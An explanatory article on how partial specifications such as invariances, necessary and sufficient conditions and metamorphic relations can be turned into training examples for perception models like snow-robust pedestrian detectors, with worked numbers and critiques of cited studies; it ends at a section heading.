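# Using partial specifications to generate training data

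## Why examples alone do not specify what a model should do

A partial specification is a rule that every correct answer of a computer program must obey, but that does not settle what each answer should be. For example, adding snow to a street scene must not change whether a car's camera system detects a pedestrian in it. Machine-learning models ordinarily train on examples, so engineers can turn this rule into training examples. They take a picture that a person has already labelled, add snow to it by computer, keep the label, and train the model on both versions.

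Most models of this kind are built by supervised learning, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes as learning a function from a finite set of input-output pairs. In the paper's example, the input is an array of pixels and the output is "yes" or "no", depending on whether the image shows a pedestrian. The function is usually a neural network, a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers. Developers label each picture with the right output, but they never write down what a pedestrian looks like. A training algorithm then runs the network on the pictures, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference.

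The developers want to know how often the finished model will be wrong on the road. Let h be the model, x a new picture and y its correct label. The true error, R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], is the probability of a wrong answer on a picture taken at random from everything the camera will meet. Nobody can compute it, as Mohseni, Yu and colleagues explain in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2022), because nobody knows the distribution of those pictures. So developers estimate it by testing the model on labelled pictures kept out of training. If the model makes k mistakes on m held-out pictures, the estimate is k/m. This estimate is good as long as the held-out pictures come from the same source as the pictures the model will see in use. Developers usually split one collection at random, which ensures that the training and test pictures are alike but not that either set resembles what the camera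 will meet next January.

### A clear-weather detector in the snow

A pedestrian detector trained on clear days may have to work in snow. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video, and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another collection, ACDC. They measured average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false alarms. For people, the score fell by 1% to 11% in snow, depending on the detector, 21% to 27% in rain and 35% to 49% at night. For buses, it fell by 45% to 66% in snow. The detector with the best clear-weather scores found 55% of the labelled people in clear weather, 47% in snow and 36% at night.

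These figures reflect both the weather and everything else that differs between the two collections. All five detectors scored at least as well on buses in fog as in clear weather, although fog does not make buses easier to see, and the fog pictures contain only 23 buses. The snow pictures contain 68 buses and 778 people, so the result for people, which shows a smaller drop, is more reliable. In this experiment, snow lowered the scores for pedestrians moderately and darkness lowered them a great deal, and nobody could have predicted either effect from the clear-weather test.

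The general name for such a change between training and use is distribution shift. Mohseni and colleagues give weather and lighting as examples of the kind in which the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data in a way that matters for the output. For the clear-weather detector, a picture of a whiteout with a person in a pale coat at its centre would qualify. (Mohseni and colleagues keep the term for stranger inputs, such as a character from an alphabet that a handwriting reader never learned.)

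Weather is also a nuisance variable, something that varies in the input but should not affect the output. Photos of a woman on a crossing at noon, at dusk and in falling snow differ in almost every pixel, but the right answer is "yes" for each of them. Whether something is a nuisance variable depends on the task. Snow should affect the output of a program that decides when to start the wipers.

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In the standard example, most photographed cows stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a more worrying case. A classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned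 to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's usual rate. A pedestrian detector could fail in the same way if most people in its clear-day training pictures had a crisp shadow at their feet, because snow clouds would remove the shadow.

Very large training sets have not removed such cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 vision-language models (models that answer questions about pictures) from 2024 and 2025. An open umbrella could lead a model to report rain under a sunny sky, and ski poles could lead it to describe a person walking as skiing. OpenAI's o3 got 29% of 124 such questions right, compared with 85% of ordinary questions from the same sources; random guessing would have scored 41%. Yang and colleagues chose the questions from GPT-4o's errors, so the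 scores don't measure how common the problem is, but they do show that the same cues mislead models from several companies.

### Many functions fit the same examples

These failures occur because a finite set of examples is compatible with many functions. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules therefore gave perfect answers: judge by shape, count the white pixels, or look at the position. A person would judge by shape, but the network learned to use position, and its performance dropped to chance when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around. Testing on held-out pictures with the original arrangement could not have revealed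 this, because all three rules classify those pictures correctly.

The rule a network learns is partly predictable. In the experiments of *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), where several cues predicted the label equally well, networks leaned towards simple ones, such as colour. But much also depends on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting values. On ordinary held-out pictures, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's rank on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones.

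The 50 networks went wrong in different ways, which means that the training pictures did not determine which rule they learned. Training data are sometimes bad, but if these pictures had taught a single mistaken rule, all 50 networks would have gone wrong in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger classifier that was ten points more accurate on the ordinary test. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that when the examples fit several solutions, the designers have to supply more information about the task.

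People also cannot tell by eye which changes a model will tolerate. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested open-weight vision-language models of up to 30 billion parameters on questions about altered pictures. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a light blur, as if through rippled glass, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the pictures upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded distortions did at full strength. Some of that last drop may be reasonable, because turning a picture upside down changes the correct answer to a question about which object is above another.

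### Making more examples

The obvious remedy is to supply the missing pictures through data augmentation, which means adding altered or synthetic examples to a training set. Its simplest forms need only a few lines of code. If a street scene is mirrored from left to right, the woman on the crossing is still a pedestrian, so the copy can keep the label "yes". The label also stays correct if the scene is shifted by a few pixels, although a detector's boxes must move with the picture. These copies add information that the collection may have lacked, because they show that walking direction and position in the frame don't affect whether someone is a pedestrian. If Geirhos and colleagues had shifted their stars and moons during training, position would have stopped predicting the label. If they had also varied the sizes, counting white pixels would have failed too, leaving shape as the rule that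 still worked. Every alteration takes some judgement about the task, since some alterations change the correct label, as when mirroring turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign.

Adding snow to a picture is much harder to program than mirroring it. Snow whitens the ground, hides the kerb, flattens the light and settles on hats and shoulders. Programmed imitations exist, and D'Amour and colleagues tested with altered pictures from a set that includes simulated snow. For more realistic snow, engineers use generators, which are networks trained to produce or alter pictures.

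*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives either a generated picture or a real one and estimates which it is. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart more reliably, and adjusts the generator to make pictures that are more likely to pass as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. After training, only the generator is used to make pictures, as *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, explains. A generator can also start from a photograph instead of random numbers. It can then turn a summer street into a winter one, provided that further terms in its training keep the street the same.

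Diffusion models generate pictures differently. Developers add random noise to a real picture in many small steps until only noise remains, and train a network to estimate the noise at any stage. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, often guided by a written description. To alter an existing photograph, the program adds noise only part of the way and then removes it under a new description, such as "the same street in heavy snow". Yang and colleagues used a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, to draw scenes with and without a misleading object, and had people check that the pictures matched the descriptions. This check was sensible because a generator also learns from examples, and nobody has defined snow for it or specified that a pedestrian must still be there after the edit.

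### What a specification covers

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "specification" broadly, to mean conveying to a learning system what its designers want from it. Safety engineers use the word more strictly, for a statement of required behaviour against which they can check a program. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, assumes that engineers have a complete statement of this kind for each component. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace it. A requirement such as "detect obstacles within 10 meters" applies to every obstacle in every street, a potentially infinite number of cases. A set of 12,424 labelled pictures gives the right answer only for those pictures, and the set remains finite however many more a generator adds. Good results on the training pictures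 prove little, because training adjusted the model to fit them.

The gap is dangerous because many of the situations in which a mistake kills are rare. Suppose one street picture in 100,000 shows a person lying in the road. A random collection of 12,424 pictures then has an 88% chance of containing no such picture, and a test set of 3,563, the size Mahin and colleagues used for clear weather, has a 96% chance. A model that missed every such person would lose 0.001 percentage points of accuracy.

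Datasets of real driving images contain few examples of bad weather, let alone rare events. *SnowyLane* (2025) reports that BDD100K has only a few pictures of falling snow and none of snow-covered roads, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Foggy Driving, a well-known test set for fog, has 101 real pictures. Waymo has collected much more. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles driven in snow, in conditions from a light dusting to a whiteout. Yet Waymo still relies on simulation for events like the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. In August 2026, when Waymo's cars were in 15 American cities, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that they kept running into situations they were not prepared for.

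Developers may be able to write a full specification for obstacles, without examples, because suitable sensors can measure whether something solid is in the way. They cannot do this for pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki try describing a pedestrian as two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. This leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person who has lost an arm, and anyone whose head is behind a parked van. Each correction to the definition leads to another exception, and words like "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

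Someone who cannot define a pedestrian can still state requirements that any correct pedestrian detector must meet. If the correct answer for a picture is "yes", it must stay "yes" when the person stands a metre further to the left, or when it starts to snow, at least while a human observer could see the person. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, built a checkable requirement on this idea: a change to a picture that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the machine's. To measure how much change people tolerate, they ran experiments in which about 2,000 participants had to recognise cars in pictures altered in eight ways, from blur to artificial frost. For frost, the resulting requirement was that a system's accuracy must not fall for any damage up to 0.84, on a scale from 0 (no visible damage) to 1. This requirement does not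 define a car, but it applies even to frosted pictures of cars that no data set contains.

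## Partial specifications and how they are turned into training examples

The requirement for frosted pictures is an example of a general form that Salay and Czarnecki described while adapting ISO 26262 to machine learning. Many of the standard's methods for checking software compare a program with its specification. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of these methods would still apply to a learned component, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. With a specification, 97% of the testing methods apply even if nobody can follow the model's internal workings, compared with only about half without a specification, even if engineers can follow those workings.

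Nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian, so they propose that engineers write the strongest partial one they can, along with a separate list of what the data set must contain. Where a complete specification is possible, they would have engineers program the component by hand instead of using machine learning. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, still caution that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit such components.

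### Partial and complete specifications

A simple specification consists of a precondition, which defines the legal inputs, and a postcondition, which must be true of each legal input and its output together. If F is the function that the engineers want, then (x, F(x)) must satisfy the postcondition for every input x that satisfies the precondition.

Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification may allow several, but it must allow at least one, because otherwise no program could satisfy it. For example, a square root program has the precondition that its input x is not negative, and its postcondition might be that the output squared equals x. This specification is partial because it allows both 3 and −3 when x = 9. If the engineers add that the output must not be negative, only 3 remains and the specification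 is complete.

A pedestrian classifier F outputs either "yes" or "no", and rules can constrain both outputs. If an input x meets a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian, then F(x) must be "yes". Salay and Czarnecki use having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head as a sufficient condition. Unlike a definition, a sufficient condition may leave out some pedestrians, because it implies nothing about inputs that don't meet it. A necessary condition is a property that every pedestrian has, so F(x) must be "no" for any x that lacks it. Salay and Czarnecki use being less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall as a necessary condition.

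Other rules concern pairs of inputs. An invariance is a change g to the input that leaves the output unchanged, so F(g(x)) = F(x) for every x. An equivariance is a change g to the input that produces a stated change g' in the output, so F(g(x)) = g'(F(x)). For example, if a program lowers the resolution of pictures, rotating its input by 90 degrees should rotate its output by 90 degrees. A complete specification already implies such rules, but adding them to a partial specification can rule out functions that all its other conditions allow.

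A rule that must hold "for every x" can be too strong. One of Salay and Czarnecki's invariances for the pedestrian classifier moves the contents of a picture one pixel to the right. If the vacated column is filled with black, 1,280 such moves turn a picture 1,280 pixels wide entirely black. If every move must preserve the answer, then every picture must get the same answer as a black one, so the classifier must always answer "yes" or always answer "no". Adding snow causes the same problem, because enough snow will hide anyone. A usable rule therefore needs a precondition, for instance that a human observer could still see the person after the change. Hu and colleagues' experiments with altered pictures of cars were a way to measure where that limit lies.

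### From a rule to a labelled picture

Salay and Czarnecki describe how to produce training examples from each kind of rule. Engineers make pictures that satisfy a sufficient condition and label them "yes". For instance, a graphics program could place a jointed human figure on a street in thousands of standing poses. Engineers also make pictures that break a necessary condition and label them "no". One example is a picture of a street where the only upright object is a 12-foot post.

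An invariance can produce new training examples from pictures that already have labels. If a person has correctly labeled picture x as y, then y = F(x). Since F(g(x)) = F(x), y is also the correct label for the altered picture g(x), so the pair (g(x), y) can be added to the training set. With an equivariance, the new pair is (g(x), g'(y)). For example, if a detector's label is a box from column 200 to column 260 of a picture 1,280 pixels wide, the label of the mirrored picture is a box from column 1,020 to column 1,080.

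Salay and Czarnecki's main example is a function called addSnow, which takes a street scene and returns the same scene with snow. They suggest implementing it with a GAN. If adding snow, changing the scene to dusk and mirroring it each preserve the answer, so does any combination of them, and one labelled picture becomes eight, counting the original. The 12,424 clear-weather pictures in Mahin and colleagues' experiment would become 99,392 without any further labelling. Combining edits also increases labelling errors. If the snow and dusk edits each make the label wrong for 5% of pictures, independently of each other, almost 10% of the pictures that undergo both end up with a wrong label.

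Salay and Czarnecki use "known unknowns" for inputs that nobody has collected but that resemble a collected input closely enough for such a rule to supply their labels, such as a familiar crossing under snow. All other uncollected inputs are "unknown unknowns". For example, if nobody in the original pictures is lying in the road, nobody in the 99,392 is either, because none of the three edits changes a person's posture. For unknown unknowns, Salay and Czarnecki suggest simulating rare events and giving the car a detector for unfamiliar scenes, so that it can fall back on an emergency action.

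### A wheelchair, a mannequin and a statue

The two pedestrian rules look sensible until someone applies them to awkward cases.

| What the picture shows | Correct answer | Two legs, two arms, torso and head, standing (sufficient) | Less than 8 feet tall (necessary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | yes | requires "yes" | leaves it open |
| Wheelchair user | yes | leaves it open | leaves it open |
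| Shop-window mannequin | no | requires "yes" | leaves it open |
| Ten-foot statue of a standing man | no | requires "yes" | requires "no" |

The two rules require a classifier to answer both "yes" and "no" for the statue, which is impossible, so together they are not a valid partial specification. Engineers can fix this by adding the height limit to the sufficient condition, but a life-size statue would still count as a pedestrian. Height is also hard to check in a single photograph, since a distant tower and a nearby child can cover the same number of pixels.

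The mannequin satisfies the sufficient condition but is not a pedestrian, so the condition is not really sufficient. Salay and Czarnecki allow for this by claiming only that both rules hold with high probability. They also suggest rules about context, for instance that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. To apply that rule, a program would have to recognise shop windows and distinguish a figure behind the glass from somebody walking in front of it.

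Neither rule settles the case of the wheelchair user, so the model depends entirely on the examples. Pictures made from the sufficient condition could make things worse, because everybody in them stands, and adding thousands of them would shrink the share of wheelchair users in the training set. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, from the disability-rights organisation DREDF, describes a researcher's test of a model on pictures of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person, and its output was that the car should drive on through the intersection. This is an anecdote about one model. Still, the rules don't cover the case where a mistake matters most, since failing to brake for a wheelchair user can kill, while braking for a mannequin is only a nuisance.

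Invariances avoid much of this trouble because they reuse labels that people have already given. If a person has labelled a picture of a wheelchair user "yes" for pedestrian, the snow rule gives the same label to a copy with snow added, without needing a description of a pedestrian.

### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki also write their sufficient condition as a formula in first-order logic. It requires the picture to contain two distinct legs, two distinct arms, a torso and a head, with the legs, torso and arms connected. As printed, the formula does not require the head to be connected or the figure to be standing, so a seated figure with a detached head would satisfy it.

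That slip is easy to correct, but nobody can check the corrected formula against a picture, because a leg is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a related problem in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning. They suggest describing people in a form closer to pictures, such as a wire-frame body with joints. Engineers have detected pedestrians with the Deformable Part Model, which represents an object as a set of parts that can shift relative to one another. The model still learns partly from examples, but Salay and Czarnecki accept it as a specification because people can inspect and understand the result.

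The snow rule, F(addSnow(x)) = F(x), has its own grounding problem because addSnow has no definition, and a trained generator has to take the place of one. Whatever the generator does to a picture is what "adding snow" means in the training set. If it paints over a child at the far end of the street, the training set gains a picture of an empty street labeled "yes", even though the rule as people understand it is correct.

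### Other uses of the same rule

Besides generating data, a partial specification can guide the choice of model. Salay and Czarnecki consider it most effective to choose a kind of model that obeys the rule by construction. A convolutional network, the standard type for pictures, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position, so when a picture shifts, the detections shift with it, except near the edges. This is true of every picture, including those nobody thought to collect. Researchers have built similar layers for rotation, which was possible because rotation, unlike snow, has an exact formula.

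Engineers commonly use data augmentation for changes that the architecture does not cover, as *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) explains. That paper analyses augmentation as averaging over a group, a collection of changes that includes the exact reverse of each one. Rotations form a group, but snowfall does not because it hides things that no later step can recover, so a theorem about groups does not automatically apply to addSnow. Even for changes that do form a group, training on altered pictures does not normally guarantee that the finished model obeys the rule. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) investigates when it does. Its guarantee covers ensembles, which are many separately trained networks whose outputs engineers average, so it would not apply to a car with a single network.

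Engineers can also put the rule into the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. A consistency loss adds a penalty whenever the model gives different answers for x and addSnow(x). This method still needs the generator but not a label for x, so it can use the enormous supply of unlabelled pictures. Salay and Czarnecki wrote in 2018 that research on building such knowledge into training was at an early stage.

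In *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training*, a student project at the Technical University of Munich, Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru (2024) tried several methods of this type on small pictures of digits and everyday objects. One of them, FixMatch, gives the model a lightly altered picture. If the model's answer is confident enough, that answer becomes the label for a heavily altered version of the same picture. The total loss is L = L_sup + λL_unsup, where L_sup measures errors on pictures with human labels, L_unsup measures errors on pictures the model labelled itself, and λ sets the balance between them. Models gained 17 percentage points on average on the project's own measure of robustness. With FixMatch, a model that is confident in a wrong answer will learn to repeat it under every alteration.

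A rule can also be useful after training, while the car is on the road. Salay and Czarnecki sketch a fallback in which a simple program treats any object less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian whenever the trained detector has low confidence. This rule was almost useless for making training pictures, but it is more useful here because it makes the car cautious about the wheelchair user, though also about litter bins. The fallback would not have helped if the detector had missed her with high confidence, because it runs only when confidence is low.

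### Searching for missing pedestrians

An invariance can only be used to alter existing images. In *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) instead looked for kinds of pedestrian that were missing entirely from a data set.

They first collected words from Google Books that often appear within a few words of "pedestrian", and kept those whose meaning is close to it according to a statistical measure. This left 135 words, including "wheelchair", "blind" and "jaywalking". A program then turned many of them into short rules based on their part of speech, which produced both "pedestrian has-a wheelchair" and "pedestrian has-a motorist". Next, they combined five image collections totaling 52,010 images and ran a network on them that describes how the objects in a scene relate to each other. Its output included pedestrians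 carrying umbrellas, riding skateboards and walking on snow.

Barzamini and colleagues call these results partial specifications, but the results do not fit Salay and Czarnecki's definition. Having a wheelchair is not necessary for being a pedestrian, since most pedestrians have none. A wheelchair in a picture is not sufficient either, because it may be empty. The rules make more sense as a list of variants that a data set should contain, which is the other document Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to write.

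To test whether such a list helps, Barzamini and colleagues identified variants that were missing from one collection, CityPersons, but appeared in the other four. They retrieved 2,797 real photographs of those variants and added 1,992 of them to the training pictures, keeping the rest for validation and testing. They trained each of two detectors twice, once on the original pictures and once on the enlarged set. Their main measure was mean average precision, and they counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the labelled box by at least half.

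On the test pictures, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.71 for a detector built on the ResNet-50 network and from 0.38 to 0.60 for one built on Darknet-53. To check whether any additional pictures would have produced similar gains, Barzamini and colleagues also trained the Darknet detector with the same number of extra pictures chosen at random, and it scored 0.58. Random pictures therefore account for 0.20 of the 0.22 gain, and the rules for 0.02. Under a stricter measure, which averages over several degrees of overlap, the scores were 0.15 with the original set, 0.25 with random additions and 0.27 with those chosen by the rules.

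Barzamini and colleagues give only thin evidence for their conclusion that choosing pictures by rule is better than choosing them at random. They trained the detector once for each condition, and a difference of 0.02 could easily come from the random seed. The test also favoured their method, because 395 of its 841 pictures came from the photographs they had selected for missing variants. A list of variants ought to help most with rare groups such as wheelchair users, but they report no separate score for any such group, and a detector could miss every member of these groups and still have a good average score.

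### Training on metamorphic relations

Software testers were using rules of this kind, which they call metamorphic relations, long before anyone applied them to pedestrian detectors. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, give an example using the sine function. If a program computes the sine of 28 degrees as 0.4695, a tester may not know whether that is right. But the sine of 388 degrees must be the same, because 388 degrees is 28 degrees plus a full circle, so if the program gives a different number, it must contain a mistake.

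A metamorphic relation links two or more inputs of a function F with their outputs, and is a necessary property of F. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write it as R(x₁, …, xₙ, F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)) in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies. Salay and Czarnecki's equivariances are a special case with two inputs, in which the output for one input determines the output for the other.

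Many relations are looser than that. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, used two of them to look for spurious cues. Changing the background of a picture should leave the model's output similar, and removing the object should make the output different. In their tests, more than 5.3% of the correct answers from ten image classifiers were based on something other than the object, as were more than 8.5% of those from ten object detectors.

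Changing a picture's background gives a new training example immediately, since the old label still applies. Removing the object does so only if ruling out the old label leaves a single alternative. If the task is to say whether a picture contains a pedestrian, removing the only pedestrian changes the label from "yes" to "no". But if a classifier must choose among a thousand kinds of object, ruling out the old label leaves 999 candidates.

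Chen and colleagues used relations that supply a label to train LeNet5, a small network, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The relations covered rotating, shifting, scaling, mirroring and distorting a digit. To keep the comparison fair, they kept the training sets the same size. In the rotation experiment, one network trained on 1,500 original pictures, and the other trained on the same set with 90 pictures replaced by rotated versions of ones that remained. The network trained with rotated digits was more accurate on new digits, and the other four relations also improved accuracy, each at a significance level of 5%.

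This test is stricter than those in most augmentation studies, because the altered pictures had to be more useful than the real ones they replaced. However, Chen and colleagues report p-values but no accuracies, so a reader cannot tell how large the improvement was. They also report one setting for each relation, with the share of altered pictures ranging from 3% to 25%, and claim an advantage only "under certain settings". If they tried many settings and chose the best, the p-values make the results look stronger than they are.

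The mirroring relation is a simple example of a relation with a precondition. Chen and colleagues applied it only to the digits 0, 1 and 8, because mirroring the others can produce a shape that is no longer a properly written digit, such as a backwards 7. Someone had to notice this before generating the training set.

### Rules written by language models

Finding rules and their preconditions takes time and expertise, and testers have started to give some of this work to language models. In the studies that Zheng and colleagues survey, models propose metamorphic relations from requirements, documentation and source code. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to driving in *AutoMT*. They collected 38 traffic rules from Germany and 72 from California and had three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B, rewrite each as a relation with a fixed structure. GPT-4o then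 answered three yes-or-no questions about each candidate, and the program kept the best. The rule about stopping at a red light became a relation in which the car should slow down if the program adds a red light at the roadside as the car approaches an intersection.

Three experts in metamorphic testing judged whether the relations matched the traffic rules. They agreed for 93% of the German relations and 94% of the Californian ones. Most failures came from missing preconditions. One relation required a car to slow down whenever a 50 km/h sign appeared, even if it was already driving at 30 km/h. Another required a car to keep its current speed when a light turned green, so a car waiting at the light would have stayed there. Liang and colleagues dealt with this by having another model select scenes in which each relation made sense.

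Making the pictures was much harder than writing the rules. The program used image generators to add objects or change the weather, then checked each result automatically. Only 41% of the German cases and 48% of the Californian ones passed, chiefly because the edited picture often did not show the intended change. Cases based on nine relations written by human experts failed for the same main reason, with 50% and 39% passing, respectively. One generator also removed trees to make room for the pedestrians it was adding. These results fit the grounding problem well, since people and language models could both state the rules but the program failed to carry them out about half the time. Newer generators may do better.

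Liang and colleagues used their relations to test driving models but did not train on them. Training would have been difficult because a driving model learns from specific numbers, such as 8 metres per second, and a relation like "slow down" only implies that the speed should be lower than before. Engineers could add a loss term that penalises any speed that fails to drop, but they could not make an ordinary labelled example from the relation.

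People also disagreed with the relations more often than the experts' ratings would suggest. When 15 licensed drivers judged the driving models' responses in 118 of the cases that passed the checks, their verdicts matched the relations' 66% of the time. In one case, the program had added snow and the model had kept its speed. This violated the relation, but drivers thought the road looked safe enough. Adding snow should not change a pedestrian detector's output, but it may well change the right speed, and no traffic rule in the study specified by how much.

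## How transformed examples teach a model to ignore a change

Suppose engineers have solved the grounding problem for snow. Their addSnow function makes realistic snow and never hides a pedestrian, so every altered picture should keep its old label. They still have to decide how to train on the altered pictures, and the three usual methods can produce different models.

### Three training objectives

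Let h be the model and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) the labelled pictures. The loss ℓ(h(x), y) grows as the model gives the correct label y a lower probability. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Let G be a set of changes that preserve the label, such as adding snow at ten depths.

The simplest objective is the average loss over altered copies:

(1/n) Σᵢ E_g[ℓ(h(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)]

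Here E_g is the average over changes g picked at random from G. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* shows that picking one random change per picture at each training step amounts to minimising this average, so engineers don't have to make every copy of every picture. Apart from making the snow, each step then takes no more computation than in ordinary training.

A consistency loss compares the model's outputs with each other:

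(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ E_{x,g}[d(h(x), h(g(x)))]

The function d measures how far apart two outputs are, and λ sets how much the difference counts. The second term can use unlabelled pictures, but it requires running the model on both versions of each picture and choosing λ. Some variants compare subgroups of the data instead of two versions of one picture.

The third objective is the loss on the worst copy:

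(1/n) Σᵢ max_{g∈G} ℓ(h(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

This is called min-max training because it minimises a maximum. With ten depths of snow, each training step needs ten runs of the model just to find the worst copy. If the changes vary continuously, a program can only search for a bad copy and may miss the worst one. Researchers have also used this objective with learned weather generators.

Three hypothetical models each classify ten pictures of the same street scene with a pedestrian, each with a different depth of snow. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of about 90% in nine pictures and 5% in the one with the deepest snow, so its losses are about 0.1 nine times and 3 once. Model B gives the correct answer about 61% every time, a loss of 0.5. Model A has the lower average loss (0.39 against 0.5), but model B has the lower worst-case loss (0.5 against 3). The third model gives the correct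 answer 5% at every depth, and on the clear picture too, so its consistency penalty is zero even though its outputs are wrong. A consistency loss therefore always needs the ordinary loss beside it.

Min-max training often lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained two image classifiers to withstand the worst small changes in pixel values. Giving robustness more weight in training raised accuracy on altered pictures but lowered it on the originals.

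The average loss and the consistency loss are more closely related than they look. Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, worked out the relation for squared error, where y and h(x) are numbers:

(y − h(g(x)))² = (y − h(x))² + (h(x) − h(g(x)))² + 2(y − h(x))(h(x) − h(g(x)))

The left side of the equation is the error on the altered copy. The right side is the sum of the error on the original, a consistency penalty and a cross term. If y = 1 and the model outputs 0.8 on the clear picture and 0.5 on the snowy one, the equation becomes 0.25 = 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.12. If the two outputs are swapped, it becomes 0.04 = 0.25 + 0.09 − 0.30. The consistency penalty is 0.09 in both cases, but training on the snowy copy barely penalises the model in the second case, because it already does well in snow.

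The cross term averages to zero over the data if the model is already invariant, or if its output for each input equals the average correct label for that input. So for a model that fits the original data as well as possible, adding transformed examples is the same as adding a consistency penalty. Leen's result concerns the model that training should end with, and the two methods may still reach that model differently.

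### Shape and background

A small example shows why any of this changes what a model relies on. Suppose a classifier must choose between two equally common labels using two cues. The shape of the object points to the correct label in 90% of pictures and the background in 95%, independently of each other once the label is given. In 1,000 training pictures, one would expect the following:

| | Background right | Background wrong |
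|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 855 | 45 |
| Shape wrong | 95 | 5 |

The two cues point to different labels in 140 pictures, and the background is right in 95 of them. The best classifier therefore ignores shape and follows the background every time, which gets 950 pictures right, or 95%. On new pictures where the background points to the wrong label 95% of the time, its accuracy falls to 5%.

Now the engineers replace every background with a random one and keep the labels. The background then matches the label half the time, whatever the label is, so it carries no information about the label. The best classifier now uses only the shape and scores 90% in both the original setting and the reversed one. That is five percentage points lower than before in the original setting and 85 points higher in the reversed one.

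They would not have to replace every background. If a share r of the training pictures has random backgrounds, the background's reliability is 0.95 − 0.45r, which falls below the shape's 90% when r exceeds one ninth. Above that share, the best classifier follows the shape whenever the cues disagree, although its confidence still varies with the background. A real network might need a larger share, since networks tend to rely on simple cues and a background's colour is often simpler than an outline.

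The other two objectives also favour a classifier that follows the shape. One that follows the background has a worst-case accuracy of 0%, because for every picture some background makes it wrong, while one that follows the shape still scores 90%. A consistency loss with a large enough λ also removes the background's influence. But all three objectives work only because somebody knew which cue was the nuisance. If the engineers had randomised the shape instead, the classifier would still have scored 95% and 5%.

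Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a real counterpart in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They took the handwritten digits of MNIST and gave each digit from 0 to 9 its own type of background texture. A standard network, ResNet, classified every training picture correctly. When they paired digits and textures at random, it got 88% wrong, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. In another version, the position of one pixel at the left edge identified the digit. When they removed only that pixel, the network got 74% wrong. The digits were legible in both experiments, but the network had hardly learned to read them because it had an easier cue.

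### Hints, virtual examples and tangents

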